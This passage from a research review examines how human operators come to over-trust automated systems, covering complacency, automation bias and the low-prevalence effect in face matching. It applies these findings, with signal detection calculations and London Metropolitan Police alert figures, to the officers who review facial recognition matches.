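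Eye-tracking studies support this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) describes research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But an operator can have that display directly in front of them and still be thinking about the joystick. Other researchers tried to prevent complacency by moving the display to the centre of the screen, without success.

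The review treats automation bias as closely related to complacency. Complacency is about how much a person checks the machine, and automation bias is about how much weight the machine's answer gets in the decision. Failing to check is one way to reach a biased decision, so the two often occur together.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. If they are right, a police force can't assume that ten years of service or a reminder in the manual will protect an officer from either problem.

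Their theory also explains how complacency could grow. An operator skips a check, and the machine turns out to be right. The operator has saved some effort and has one more reason to trust the machine, so the next check is easier to skip. With a reliable machine this can go on for a long time, and some psychologists call the result learned carelessness. This loop is a plausible theory, but it concerns what happens over many repetitions, and most of the experiments behind the review lasted an hour or two.

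### What operators of a life-support plant failed to check

Counting missed failures gives researchers very little information about people who never encountered one. Manzey's group in Berlin measured checking directly. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which ran by itself until something broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended what to do. Participants could open the system's readings to see whether the diagnosis was right. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could record how many of those each person had opened.

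In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people looked at too little of the information they needed to check an automated aid's diagnoses. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the people who had checked least. Some poor checkers avoided the mistake, so complacency made the error more likely but not inevitable.

During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked more. This fits with the conclusion that instructions don't work, but it suggests that training can help if it includes real failures.

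In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different failure, also with 24 participants. Some trainees saw the aid miss a fault and raise no alarm. Afterwards they distrusted the alarm and watched more carefully for faults that the aid had not reported, but this distrust did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. They checked the diagnoses no more than the other participants did, and they were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

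Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two more experiments on the same kind of task. The first compared three aids that automated progressively more of the task. Operators performed better with an aid than without one, as long as it worked, but those with the most highly automated aid had trouble when they had to return to working by hand. Incomplete checking and acceptance of wrong diagnoses occurred with all three aids, so leaving the final action to a person did not by itself ensure careful checking.

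In the second experiment, as people gained experience with the aid, failures changed their reliance on it more than failure-free running did. An operator who notices the aid make a mistake becomes much more careful, while one more correct answer makes only a small difference. But correct answers are far more common, so this result doesn't show which has the larger effect over time.

Manzey and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong diagnoses for three reasons. Some didn't open all the readings they needed. Some saw readings that contradicted the aid and explained them away. Others opened the right readings but didn't take them in, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. In a computer log, this last group would have appeared to check everything properly. A police force that records whether an operator opened both photographs, and for how long, would likewise be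 unable to tell whether the operator had taken them in.

### Airline crews and railway signallers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a volunteer using an unfamiliar simulator, with no passengers at risk. Observations of professionals at work are much rarer.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman sat behind airline crews on 60 ordinary flights and recorded every deviation from procedure they saw. They counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were monitoring failures, such as omitting a required callout or not verifying a setting, and 194 involved checklists. The crews noticed and corrected fewer than one in five of the 899 deviations.

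The pilots were qualified and knew that an observer was sitting behind them, which if anything should have made them more careful. Most of the deviations had no consequences, which is part of the problem, because a pilot who skips a callout and lands safely does not learn why the callout exists. But the observers saw each crew only briefly, so they could show that experienced pilots often skip checks, but not that the same pilots had once done them.

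In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 became absorbed in an indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. It crashed in Florida in clear weather. The crew were attentive to their work, but they were all working on the wrong problem, much like the people in the simulator who were busy with the joystick and the fuel.

Gouraud and colleagues' review also cites an analysis of incidents reported to NASA in which investigators suspected over-reliance on automation, and 77% of them involved a probable failure of vigilance. That figure is uncertain because crews choose which incidents to report, and investigators who already suspect over-reliance can easily see inattention in the same incident. A simulator study in the review gives more direct evidence. Pilots flying an approach thought more about unrelated matters when the automation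 was doing more and they had no need to interact with it. They spent on these thoughts some of the time that automation had freed for planning the rest of the flight.

Some railway signallers in Britain have worked with one automated system for years. On parts of the network, software sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train goes first, while a signaller watches and can step in at any time. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes and recorded whether they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something else, such as making tea or reading the newspaper.

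Signallers behaved very differently from one another, even at similar workstations. Those who intervened more, or spent more time on other things, also differed from the rest in some aspects of their trust in the system. The signallers' trust depended most on whether they understood what the system was doing, whereas trust in laboratory studies depends mostly on how reliable and competent the machine is.

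Balfe and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. People in a laboratory are new to the system and have little time to learn how it behaves. They can often only switch the automation on or off, whereas signallers constantly constrain it, for example by setting a route before the software does. Studies in nuclear control rooms have also raised doubts about how well laboratory findings apply to real workplaces. A signaller reading a newspaper may know from the timetable that nothing difficult is due for the next ten minutes, so the newspaper isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

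### How often should a person check a reliable machine?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be doing exactly the right thing, because nobody can watch everything. Such an operator will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Before calling someone complacent, a researcher must specify how often that person should have checked.

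A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine develops λ faults an hour, and each fault does damage worth *L* for every hour that it goes unnoticed. Each check costs the operator *c* in time taken from other work. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a fault waits *T*/2 hours on average before somebody finds it, so the total cost per hour is

cost = *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

Frequent checks make the first term large, and rare checks make the second term large. The cost is lowest when

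*T* = √(2*c* / λ*L*)

If engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so an operator who should have checked once a minute should now check once every ten minutes. An operator who does this makes no mistake, and the total loss falls tenfold. But if an experimenter counts a fault as missed unless it is reported within a minute, the operator's detection rate falls from 100% to 10%, which looks like a serious decline in monitoring.

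According to Merritt and colleagues, most definitions of complacency now require that a person monitors below an optimal or normative rate and performs worse as a result. That rate is hard to determine. The best answer so far comes from the Berlin experiments, which compare what people checked with what they needed to check to verify a diagnosis.

But an operator may not need the certainty that a full check provides. If an aid has been right 99 times out of 100 and a full check takes two minutes, skipping part of the check could still be sensible. The Berlin standard is a standard of verification, while Moray and Inagaki were asking for one of optimal behaviour, which depends on how much harm errors do and to whom. A pilot who checks too little shares the danger with the passengers, but a police operator who accepts a false match loses very little compared with the person who gets arrested.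 An interval between checks that suits the operator could therefore be far too long for everyone else.

The 1993 simulator results may also be partly explained as sensible behaviour, since a machine whose reliability keeps changing deserves more attention than one whose reliability is stable. It is harder to defend catching a third of the failures when the machine failed at least twice every ten minutes, especially as participants had caught more than twice as many faults without a machine's help. Whether this was irrational depends on how much they thought the joystick and fuel tasks mattered, which the detection rates don't measure.

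In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk label, an everyday notion that sounds like a cause but only renames what happened. A crew is said to have missed a descent because they were complacent, but the evidence for their complacency is that they missed it. Such an explanation fits any accident, so no evidence could count against it. It also makes it tempting to blame the crew and stop asking about the design of the cockpit.

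Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that trust in automation, situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) and mental workload are scientific ideas supported by many experiments. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from how well the person performs. A theory about them can therefore make a prediction that turns out to be false.

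They have the stronger argument, at least in the laboratory. An experimenter who records which readings a person opens can call that person complacent before anything goes wrong, then check whether the prediction comes true. In the Berlin experiments it did, though not for everyone. In the simulator studies, the effect disappeared when people had only one task, a result that could easily have gone the other way.

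Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is much stronger against accident reports, where investigators usually work backwards from the crash. The same goes for a police inquiry into a wrongful arrest. If the only evidence of complacency is that an officer accepted a false match, calling the officer complacent adds nothing to the facts. Investigators would need to find out what the officer normally checked, how much time there was and what else the officer was doing.

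### Minutes, sessions and years

The best evidence covers changes over minutes. Mackworth's observers declined within an hour, people with constant automation had fallen behind after about 20 minutes, and the single failure was easier to miss at the end of half an hour than at the beginning. Minds also wandered more as a 50-minute session went on. An operator in a camera van could experience all of these effects in one afternoon, whether on the first day or after five years. Mackworth's rest breaks suggest that the loss of vigilance largely disappears after a pause, so there is no reason to think that these losses add up from one week to the next.

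Fewer experiments have examined changes between sessions. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays, and tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People with more trust in the system monitored it less effectively. In the Berlin studies, people's experiences during training or earlier trials affected how thoroughly they checked later. Because this effect is learned, sleep won't reverse it.

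None of the experiments lasted for years. The airline crews and signallers had long experience, but the researchers observed them only briefly and had no record of how they had worked when they were new. Comparing experts with beginners doesn't solve this problem, because careless operators may have quit or been dismissed, and those who remain may have been good from the start. A proper test would follow the same operators for several years and present them with equally difficult failures at intervals. It would also have to separate a loss of attention from a loss of ability, since pilots who seldom fly by hand get worse at it however closely they watch the instruments.

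For longer periods, there is only the theory of learned carelessness and the finding that failures affect people more than smooth operation does. Together they suggest that operators gradually check less, then check much more whenever they learn that the machine has made a mistake. Pilots usually find out about a serious mistake, but a face search operator who accepts a false match may never learn that it was wrong, and checking would then continue to decline.

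## Rare errors and why reviewers miss them

An operator who has stopped checking will miss false matches, but an operator who studies both photographs every time may miss them too. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. For someone reviewing face matches, the targets are the false matches. Better software produces fewer of them, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

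### London's alerts, early and recent

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the University of Essex sat with officers in the control rooms for the last six. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, counted 46 alerts, of which 42 were eligible for analysis.

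Officers at the screens rejected 16 of the 42 alerts. They judged the other 26 credible enough to stop the person, but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 alerts were wrong and 8 were right, so only 19% of the 42 alerts were verifiably correct.

The other 81% includes 16 alerts that officers rejected by eye and four where they lost the person, so only 14 alerts, a third of the total, were proven false. The real share of false alerts was probably much higher, since most of the 16 rejections were presumably right.

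These counts also put an upper limit on how well the officers at the screens performed. If all 16 rejections were right and the four people who got away really were on the watchlist, the officers rejected 16 of 30 false matches, an error detection rate of 53%. Any other assumption gives a lower rate. So at best, the officers let through nearly half of the false matches, even though they saw them all the time. Fussey and Murray noticed a "presumption to intervene", which may be part of the reason.

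In the year to September 2025, the force counted 10 false alerts out of 2,077, or about one in 208. SE Londoner, a local news site, reports from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

The software improved between the early and recent figures, but that is not the only difference between them. POST notes that the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 analysis found a "substantial improvement" on previous years. However, the recent alerts come from a threshold of 0.6, and a lower threshold during the trials would have produced more false matches from the same software.

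The counting also differs. Fussey and Murray counted an alert as correct only after an identity check. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says its observers in London saw people trigger alerts without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded these alerts as correct without further verification. The force's count of ten false alerts may therefore be too low. Even if the real number were ten times as high, only about 5% of alerts would be false.

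The force's own error rates also fell sharply. Like Western Australia's, they are a share of all faces scanned. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, by White, Towler and colleagues, gives a rate of 0.1% for the early trials, and the recent rate is 0.0003%.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that officers didn't stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. So the operators caught at most four of the ten errors at the screen. Eight of the ten people were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

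Wrongful stops are much rarer under the newer system. Police wrongly stopped people after 14 of 42 alerts in the early trials, and after 6 of 2,077 in the recent year. Nearly all of that improvement came from fewer false alerts, so officers now get very little practice at spotting one. At the recent rate of false alerts, an officer who has judged 100 alerts has a 62% chance of never having seen a false one (0.9952^100). Western Australia's trial averaged about three alerts per deployment, and at that pace an officer would need more than thirty deployments to judge 100.

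### Where an operator draws the line

An operator comparing two photographs judges how different the faces look. Photographs of two people look more different on average than two photographs of the same person, but the two groups overlap, as the software's scores do. The operator therefore needs a cut-off for how different the faces can look before he or she rejects the alert. Lowering that cut-off means rejecting more false alerts but also more correct ones, and changing the software's threshold involves the same trade-off.

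Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from where they put the cut-off. Let *H* be the error detection rate and *F* the share of true matches that the operator needlessly rejects. The two measures are sensitivity, *d*′, and the criterion, *c*:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. A higher *d*′ means that the operator is better at telling whether two faces belong to the same person. A criterion *c* of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the operator needs strong evidence before rejecting a match. Here, a "hit" means that the operator caught a mismatch. Some face researchers use "hit" to mean that the operator accepted a match, which reverses the sign of *c*.

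Suppose an operator misses 25% of false matches and needlessly rejects 10% of true ones. Here *d*′ is 0.674 + 1.282, or 1.96, and *c* is 0.30. Some months later, the operator misses 50% of false matches but rejects only 2.5% of true ones. *d*′ is still 1.96 (0 + 1.96), but *c* has risen to 0.98. The operator is just as good at telling faces apart but has become more reluctant to reject matches, and so misses twice as many false ones. A supervisor who knew only about the misses might mistakenly order training in face comparison.

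The operator may even be making fewer mistakes overall. This table applies different cut-offs to London's 2,077 alerts, assuming that *d*′ stays at 1.96:

| Operator's cut-off | False matches caught (of 10) | True matches rejected (of 2,067) | Total mistakes | Cost if passing a false match counts 207 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 8.4 | 338 | 340 | 677 |
| *c* = 0.30 | 7.5 | 207 | 209 | 724 |
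| *c* = 0.98 | 5 | 52 | 57 | 1,087 |
| Fewest mistakes (*c* = 2.72) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1,986 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2,070 |

An operator makes the fewest mistakes by accepting almost every match. With the best cut-off, the operator catches 4% of the false matches, and removing the review would add less than one mistake.

The general rule uses a likelihood ratio: how probable the operator's impression would be if the photographs showed two people, divided by how probable it would be if they showed one. The operator should reject the match when

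likelihood ratio > (true matches / false matches) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of passing a false match)

London's odds that a match is correct are 2,067 to 10, or about 207 to 1. If both mistakes are equally bad, the operator should reject a match only when the faces are at least 207 times as likely to look that way if they belong to different people as if they belong to the same person. A neutral cut-off sets that ratio at 1, so it is the best choice only if passing a false match is about 207 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The last column of the table uses that weighting, and the neutral operator does the least harm.

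Whether one error is that much worse than the other depends on what happens after the operator accepts a match. When street officers ask someone a few questions and let them go, 207 looks much too high, especially as nearly half of London's true alerts led to an arrest. But SE Londoner describes how officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. After a retrospective search, an operator's mistake can put an innocent person in a cell, so 207 could easily be too low.

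A force could choose the ratio and tell its operators, though it may not like the trade-off. The neutral operator catches about eight false matches a year but also rejects 338 people who are on the watchlist. If the force doesn't choose, operators will set their own cut-offs, and because false matches are so rare, they will hardly notice the ones they pass.

Better information helps more than a different cut-off. Suppose that questioning the person raises *d*′ to 5. A reviewer using the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes would then catch 92% of the false matches and wrongly reject fewer than one true match in a thousand, even at odds of 207 to 1. The value of 5 is a guess, but the example shows why questioning someone in the street can expose false matches that an on-screen comparison misses.

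### Do people really miss more when mismatches are rare?

In the best-known test with faces, Papesh and Goldinger showed people a face beside an identity card and let them take as long as they liked to decide whether both showed the same person. When half of the pairs were mismatches, participants missed about 25% of them, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, report. When only 10% were mismatches, they missed nearly half. (The operator in the example above has the same miss rates, with invented rates of needless rejection.)

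Papesh and Goldinger also tried warning people after mistakes, telling them to take care and letting them change their answers, but the misses continued. This suggests that people weren't just answering too fast. A second chance can help in searches for objects such as weapons in luggage, because the searcher may have stopped looking too early. With two faces side by side there is little to search, so a better explanation is a shift in how much evidence people needed before reporting a mismatch.

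Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested whether sensitivity (*d*′) falls as well. They ran three experiments with between 83 and 91 students each. In the first, matching pairs showed photographs taken on the same day, and mismatches made up 20%, 50% or 80% of all pairs. When mismatches were rarer, students shifted their criterion towards accepting pairs as matches, but *d*′ did not change significantly. In the other two, the photographs were taken at least six months or a year apart, mismatches made up as few as 10% of pairs, and *d*′ also fell when mismatches were rarer. Police compare street footage with custody photographs that may be years old, which is closer to the later experiments.

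Professionals don't seem to do better than the public. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, recruited people who check identity documents for a living. The largest of their three experiments had 1,462 participants, including bouncers, security guards and 120 police officers. Each judged 100 pairs, comparing a video of someone turning their head with a passport photograph. Professionals and members of the public were equally prone to the low-prevalence effect. Among 403 professionals whose current jobs included checking documents, neither training nor years of experience predicted how many mismatches they wrongly accepted.

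Professionals who used digital aids at work wrongly accepted mismatches about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The aids ranged from tools for checking watermarks to software that searches mugshots. This difference doesn't show that the aids caused the errors, because people who use them may do different jobs from people who don't. The participants also came from an online panel and described their own jobs.

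The professionals' result is partly reassuring. Fake documents are presumably rare at work too, so if years of accepting nearly everyone had permanently moved their cut-offs, they should have done worse than the public. Weatherford and her co-authors suggest that professionals may treat an experiment as separate from the job. If so, the cut-off depends on how common errors are in the current task, and a police operator would miss a larger share of the tool's errors as the tool improves, even without getting worse through age or boredom.

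### The studies that found no effect

Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell came to a different conclusion in 2010. Their participants judged 50 pairs of faces, and the last pair was always a mismatch. One group had already seen 24 mismatches and the other had seen none. The group that had seen none was no more likely to miss the final mismatch. According to Weatherford and colleagues, the group that had seen 24 missed the final mismatch more often in several versions of the experiment.

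Weatherford and colleagues object that the last pair was much harder than the earlier mismatches. It averaged 0.56 on a similarity scale, while the others averaged 0.20. People who had seen 24 obvious mismatches may have come to expect obvious ones, and so missed a subtle one. This is a good objection to comparing the two groups, but it also suggests that training police operators on many easy false matches could make them worse at spotting hard ones.

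Feedback may explain more of the disagreement. Papesh and Goldinger told people when they were wrong, but Bindemann and colleagues didn't. When the students in Weatherford's study got no feedback, the frequency of mismatches had no clear effect on their accuracy. People learn from feedback that mismatches are rare, and they adjust to that. Feedback wasn't essential, though, because the criterion shifted without it in the experiment with the most varied photographs.

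Some evidence suggests that rarity can also have the opposite effect. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants sorted dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, participants started calling some of the purple ones blue. If operators did the same with faces, they would start judging some correct matches to be false.

It is hard to say which pattern police feedback would produce. A bartender who wrongly rejects an identity card soon finds out, because the customer produces another card, but probably never hears about the fake that got through. With live facial recognition, the operator's wrong acceptances are the errors that come to light, because the officer on the street discovers them, whereas a wanted person whom the operator wrongly rejects just walks away. Operators who hear about the outcome of every stop could therefore become more careful. But at London's rate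 they would hear about a false match only once in 208 alerts, and the rest of the time they would hear that the software was right.

Fatigue adds to the problem in long sessions. Alenezi and colleagues (2015), cited by both of Weatherford's teams, found that enforced rest and switching desks did not maintain accuracy in a long face-matching task. In Mackworth's clock experiment, however, regular rest prevented the vigilance decrement. Breaks may therefore help an operator who compares faces all day less than they helped someone watching a pointer.

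### When software is helping

Mueller and colleagues gave people a recommendation to review, which none of those experiments did. They used 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches. They recruited 110 Londoners in two groups and told them that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Participants judged each pair first without the software's answer and then with it. One group saw a similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

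The software improved sensitivity by about the same amount in people who saw only its verdict and people who saw its similarity score. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match" and missed more mismatches. This shift happened within the first 40 pairs and also affected the judgements they made before seeing the software's answer. The shift was smaller and slower in people who saw the similarity score, because they could see when a pair scored only just over the software's threshold.

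The software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment didn't measure how many false matches people would have caught. But it suggests that an operator's cut-off could shift soon after they start the job. An alert is also more like the verdict than the score, because only pairs above the threshold trigger an alert.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used software that did make mistakes. They gave 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches, and didn't tell them how common mismatches would be. The frequency of mismatches had no significant effect on accuracy, although people leaned towards answering "match" in the 10% and 5% blocks.

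This is weak evidence that rarity is harmless. The 5% block contained two mismatches and the 10% block four, so one unusually difficult pair could change the result. The researchers also didn't rotate the pairs between blocks. Accuracy on mismatches appeared worse in the 10% block, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it didn't appear worse in the 5% block. The photographs in each matching pair were also taken only minutes apart, which makes them much easier to match than the images an operator gets from a street camera.

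Both teams point out that volunteers lose nothing by being wrong. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which people made fewer face-matching errors when errors had consequences. A police operator has more at stake, but the effect depends on which mistakes the force notices. An operator who worries more about letting a suspect go than about stopping the wrong person will accept more matches.

The experiments provide quite strong evidence of a shift in the criterion, since it appeared even in some studies that found no loss of accuracy. It is much less certain how many more false matches people miss as a result. None of the experiments tested anything as rare as one in 208, and Weatherford and colleagues expect the effect to grow as the imbalance does.

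The few errors that remain may also be unusually hard to see. Mueller and colleagues describe earlier work in which the pairs that were hard for people tended to be hard for software too. If better software mostly removes the easy errors, the operator is left with lookalikes, and *d*′ falls along with the error rate. But facial recognition software occasionally matches two obviously different people, even people of apparently different sexes, and an operator should catch those errors at a glance. Which kind of error remains after an upgrade will depend on the software.

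### Why candidate lists are different

In a retrospective search, wrong faces are common and the right one is rare, so the same theory predicts the opposite bias. When only 10% of the pairs in Weatherford's experiments were matches, people rejected more of the genuine ones. An operator who goes through candidates one at a time could therefore become too ready to reject them and overlook the offender.

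Even an operator who is good at rejecting wrong faces can accept an innocent person, because each list contains many faces. Suppose an operator correctly rejects 97.5% of wrong faces. If the offender isn't in the database and the judgements are independent, the chance of accepting at least one innocent person from a list of *n* faces is 1 − 0.975ⁿ. That is 18% for a list of 8 faces, 40% for 20 and 92% for 100. According to White and colleagues, some lists have more than 100 faces, because the right person may rank low when the image is poor.

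Real operators seem to find even short lists difficult. White and colleagues tested staff who used facial recognition software in their daily work. The staff made errors in half of their decisions on lists of 8, either choosing the wrong person or overlooking the right one.

Operators probably don't judge each face independently, because they can look for the closest match on the whole list. Their performance then depends on how often the list contains nobody who matches. If that is rare, operators get used to finding someone and can easily miss that a list contains only strangers. A better algorithm and a larger database both make such lists rarer. They also make these lists more dangerous, because with more faces to choose from, the software can find a stranger who looks even more like the person in the footage.

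## Deference to the machine in face and fingerprint identification

The lookalikes on a candidate list would be hard to reject even if operators didn't know where they came from. Knowing that software picked these faces out of millions can also affect how operators judge the resemblance. This effect, called automation bias, can occur even in operators who aren't complacent. They may study both photographs for several minutes and still accept a false match, because the software's answer has changed how alike the faces look or how much doubt seems reasonable.

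### What a label does to a comparison

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave a paper questionnaire to 376 volunteers in Maryland and kept the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. Each volunteer looked at twelve pairs of face photographs and rated how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" in half of the labelled questionnaires and "different people" in the other half, so the labels carried no information.

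Volunteers who saw no labels judged 19% of the mismatched face pairs to be the same person. Wrongly labeling a mismatched pair "same" raised that rate to 25%, while the rate for pairs correctly labeled "different" was 17%. The labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's.

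Howard and colleagues found that the labels clearly moved the cut-off but had no clear effect on how well people told faces apart. Sensitivity (*d*′) was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" and 1.24 with "same", and the margins of error overlapped. An earlier study had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which would be a kind of complacency and should make people worse at telling them apart. The lower figure for "same" could reflect a small loss of attention in addition to the change in cut-off.

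In the earlier study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people judged pairs of faces less accurately when the label was wrong than when it was "unresolved", which gave them no answer. An operator could therefore miss a false match that he or she would have spotted without a recommendation.

People rely on the software more when the comparison is difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, made the task harder by showing 129 people each pair of faces for only two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave their own answer, saw the software's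 answer and could then change theirs. They knew the software was right on 92.3% of pairs.

Participants switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. Switching helped overall, raising their accuracy from 65% to 79%. But the software was wrong on six pairs for each participant, or 774 judgements in all, and in 138 of these the participant changed a correct answer to match the software's wrong one. They did so 33% of the time when their first answer was a guess and 7% of the time when they were "definitely" sure.

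Participants did not accept significantly more errors under time pressure. This is only weak evidence that time pressure is harmless, because they saw just two errors at each viewing time, and their accuracy on those errors fell more after two or five seconds (about 45%) than after ten (31%). They had also committed to an answer before seeing the software's. A police operator who reviews an alert lacks that protection because the alert comes first.

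### Ranks and scores on candidate lists

Fingerprint examiners face the same problem with candidate lists. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Itiel Dror and colleagues ran database searches for unknown prints and shuffled the results before showing them to working examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

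In ordinary work the top print is the most likely to be right, so studying it closely makes sense. The habit failed here because the researchers had ordered the prints so that rank no longer reflected similarity. The result doesn't show that the examiners learned to favour the top of the list from the software, since people tend to start at the top of any list, but years of using a good search system could plausibly teach that habit.

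Stewart and Kukucka tried something similar with faces. They asked 149 American adults to compare a suspect in surveillance footage with three candidates, who had been randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, people rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect (4.2 on average) and the one with the lowest as least similar (3.2). But when they had to say who committed the crime, they chose the three almost equally often.

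In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time and one had served in the military. Participants most often accused the candidate with the convictions. The scores in the first task had changed how alike the faces seemed, but that evidence is less certain because only 21 participants passed a check on whether they remembered the details they had seen.

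The candidates were all lookalikes whom the researchers had found through image searches and presumed innocent. In the task with scores, 110 people still picked one of them, and only 37 said it was none of the three.

Comparing faces is hard enough that people make such mistakes even without bias. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave lists of eight faces to 24 Australian passport staff who used facial recognition daily. The staff got 48% of the lists right, the same as a group of students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners got 69% right, mainly because they chose the wrong person less often. The passport staff had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate.

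The software in that study is now out of date, though newer software doesn't make operators better at comparing faces. In a benchmark test from the period, the study's software put the right face among the first eight in about 90% of searches, compared with 99% in the National Physical Laboratory's recent test of the British national database.

The staff made these errors because they couldn't tell many of the faces apart. They weren't deferring to a ranking, because White and colleagues had shuffled the faces and showed no scores. Someone who can't tell the faces apart has to decide on some other basis, and a police screen shows the software's rank or score.

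### How people and software perform together

In principle, a person and a program could do better together than either does alone, if the person followed the program when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested for this gain in five experiments with members of the British public. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 while seeing simulated software's answers. The researchers based the software on a real algorithm but added mistakes, because the algorithm had judged every pair correctly.

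In the first experiment, the software was right on 97.6% of the 84 pairs, and participants knew this. With its help, their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a group without help stayed at 75%. Participants using the software still made about 14 mistakes, compared with two by the software alone.

At most two of those 14 mistakes could have come from the software. In the rest, the participant had overruled a correct answer, so most of the 14 came from too little deference. But participants also accepted some of the software's errors. When it judged two different people to be the same, accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than with unaided judgement, though this figure rests on only two pairs. Participants were poor at telling the software's correct answers from its wrong ones.

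Carragher and Hancock then had the software make mistakes that should have been obvious, on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They expected participants to catch these mistakes and beat the software. Instead, participants were 83% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the software alone, and their accuracy on the obvious pairs fell.

However, participants did not follow the machine blindly. Their accuracy stayed at about 75% when the software was right only 55% of the time, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They apparently noticed that the software was poor. An operator may therefore find out fairly soon that a tool is bad, but a very good tool makes few mistakes for the operator to notice.

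In the second half of the task, people in every group became more willing to answer "same", including those who had received no help, so the software did not cause the change. A supervisor who saw an operator accept more matches late in a shift could easily mistake this drift for growing trust in the tool.

Trust seems to grow with use, and in these experiments it helped. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people software that was right on 95% of pairs. Those who trusted it more relative to their confidence in themselves improved more. Hua and colleagues note that nearly half of those who had not trusted the software beforehand said afterwards that it had helped them. On average, even the trusting participants did worse than the software alone, but a few got every pair right, so some people can follow good software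 most of the time and still catch its errors.

### When is it right to defer?

These results support an objection to human review. If software makes two mistakes where a person using it makes 14, the person should defer to it, and the best reviewer would be one who always clicked "accept". The objection is correct about average accuracy in those experiments. A police force could draw the same conclusion from its own figures if nearly all its alerts were right.

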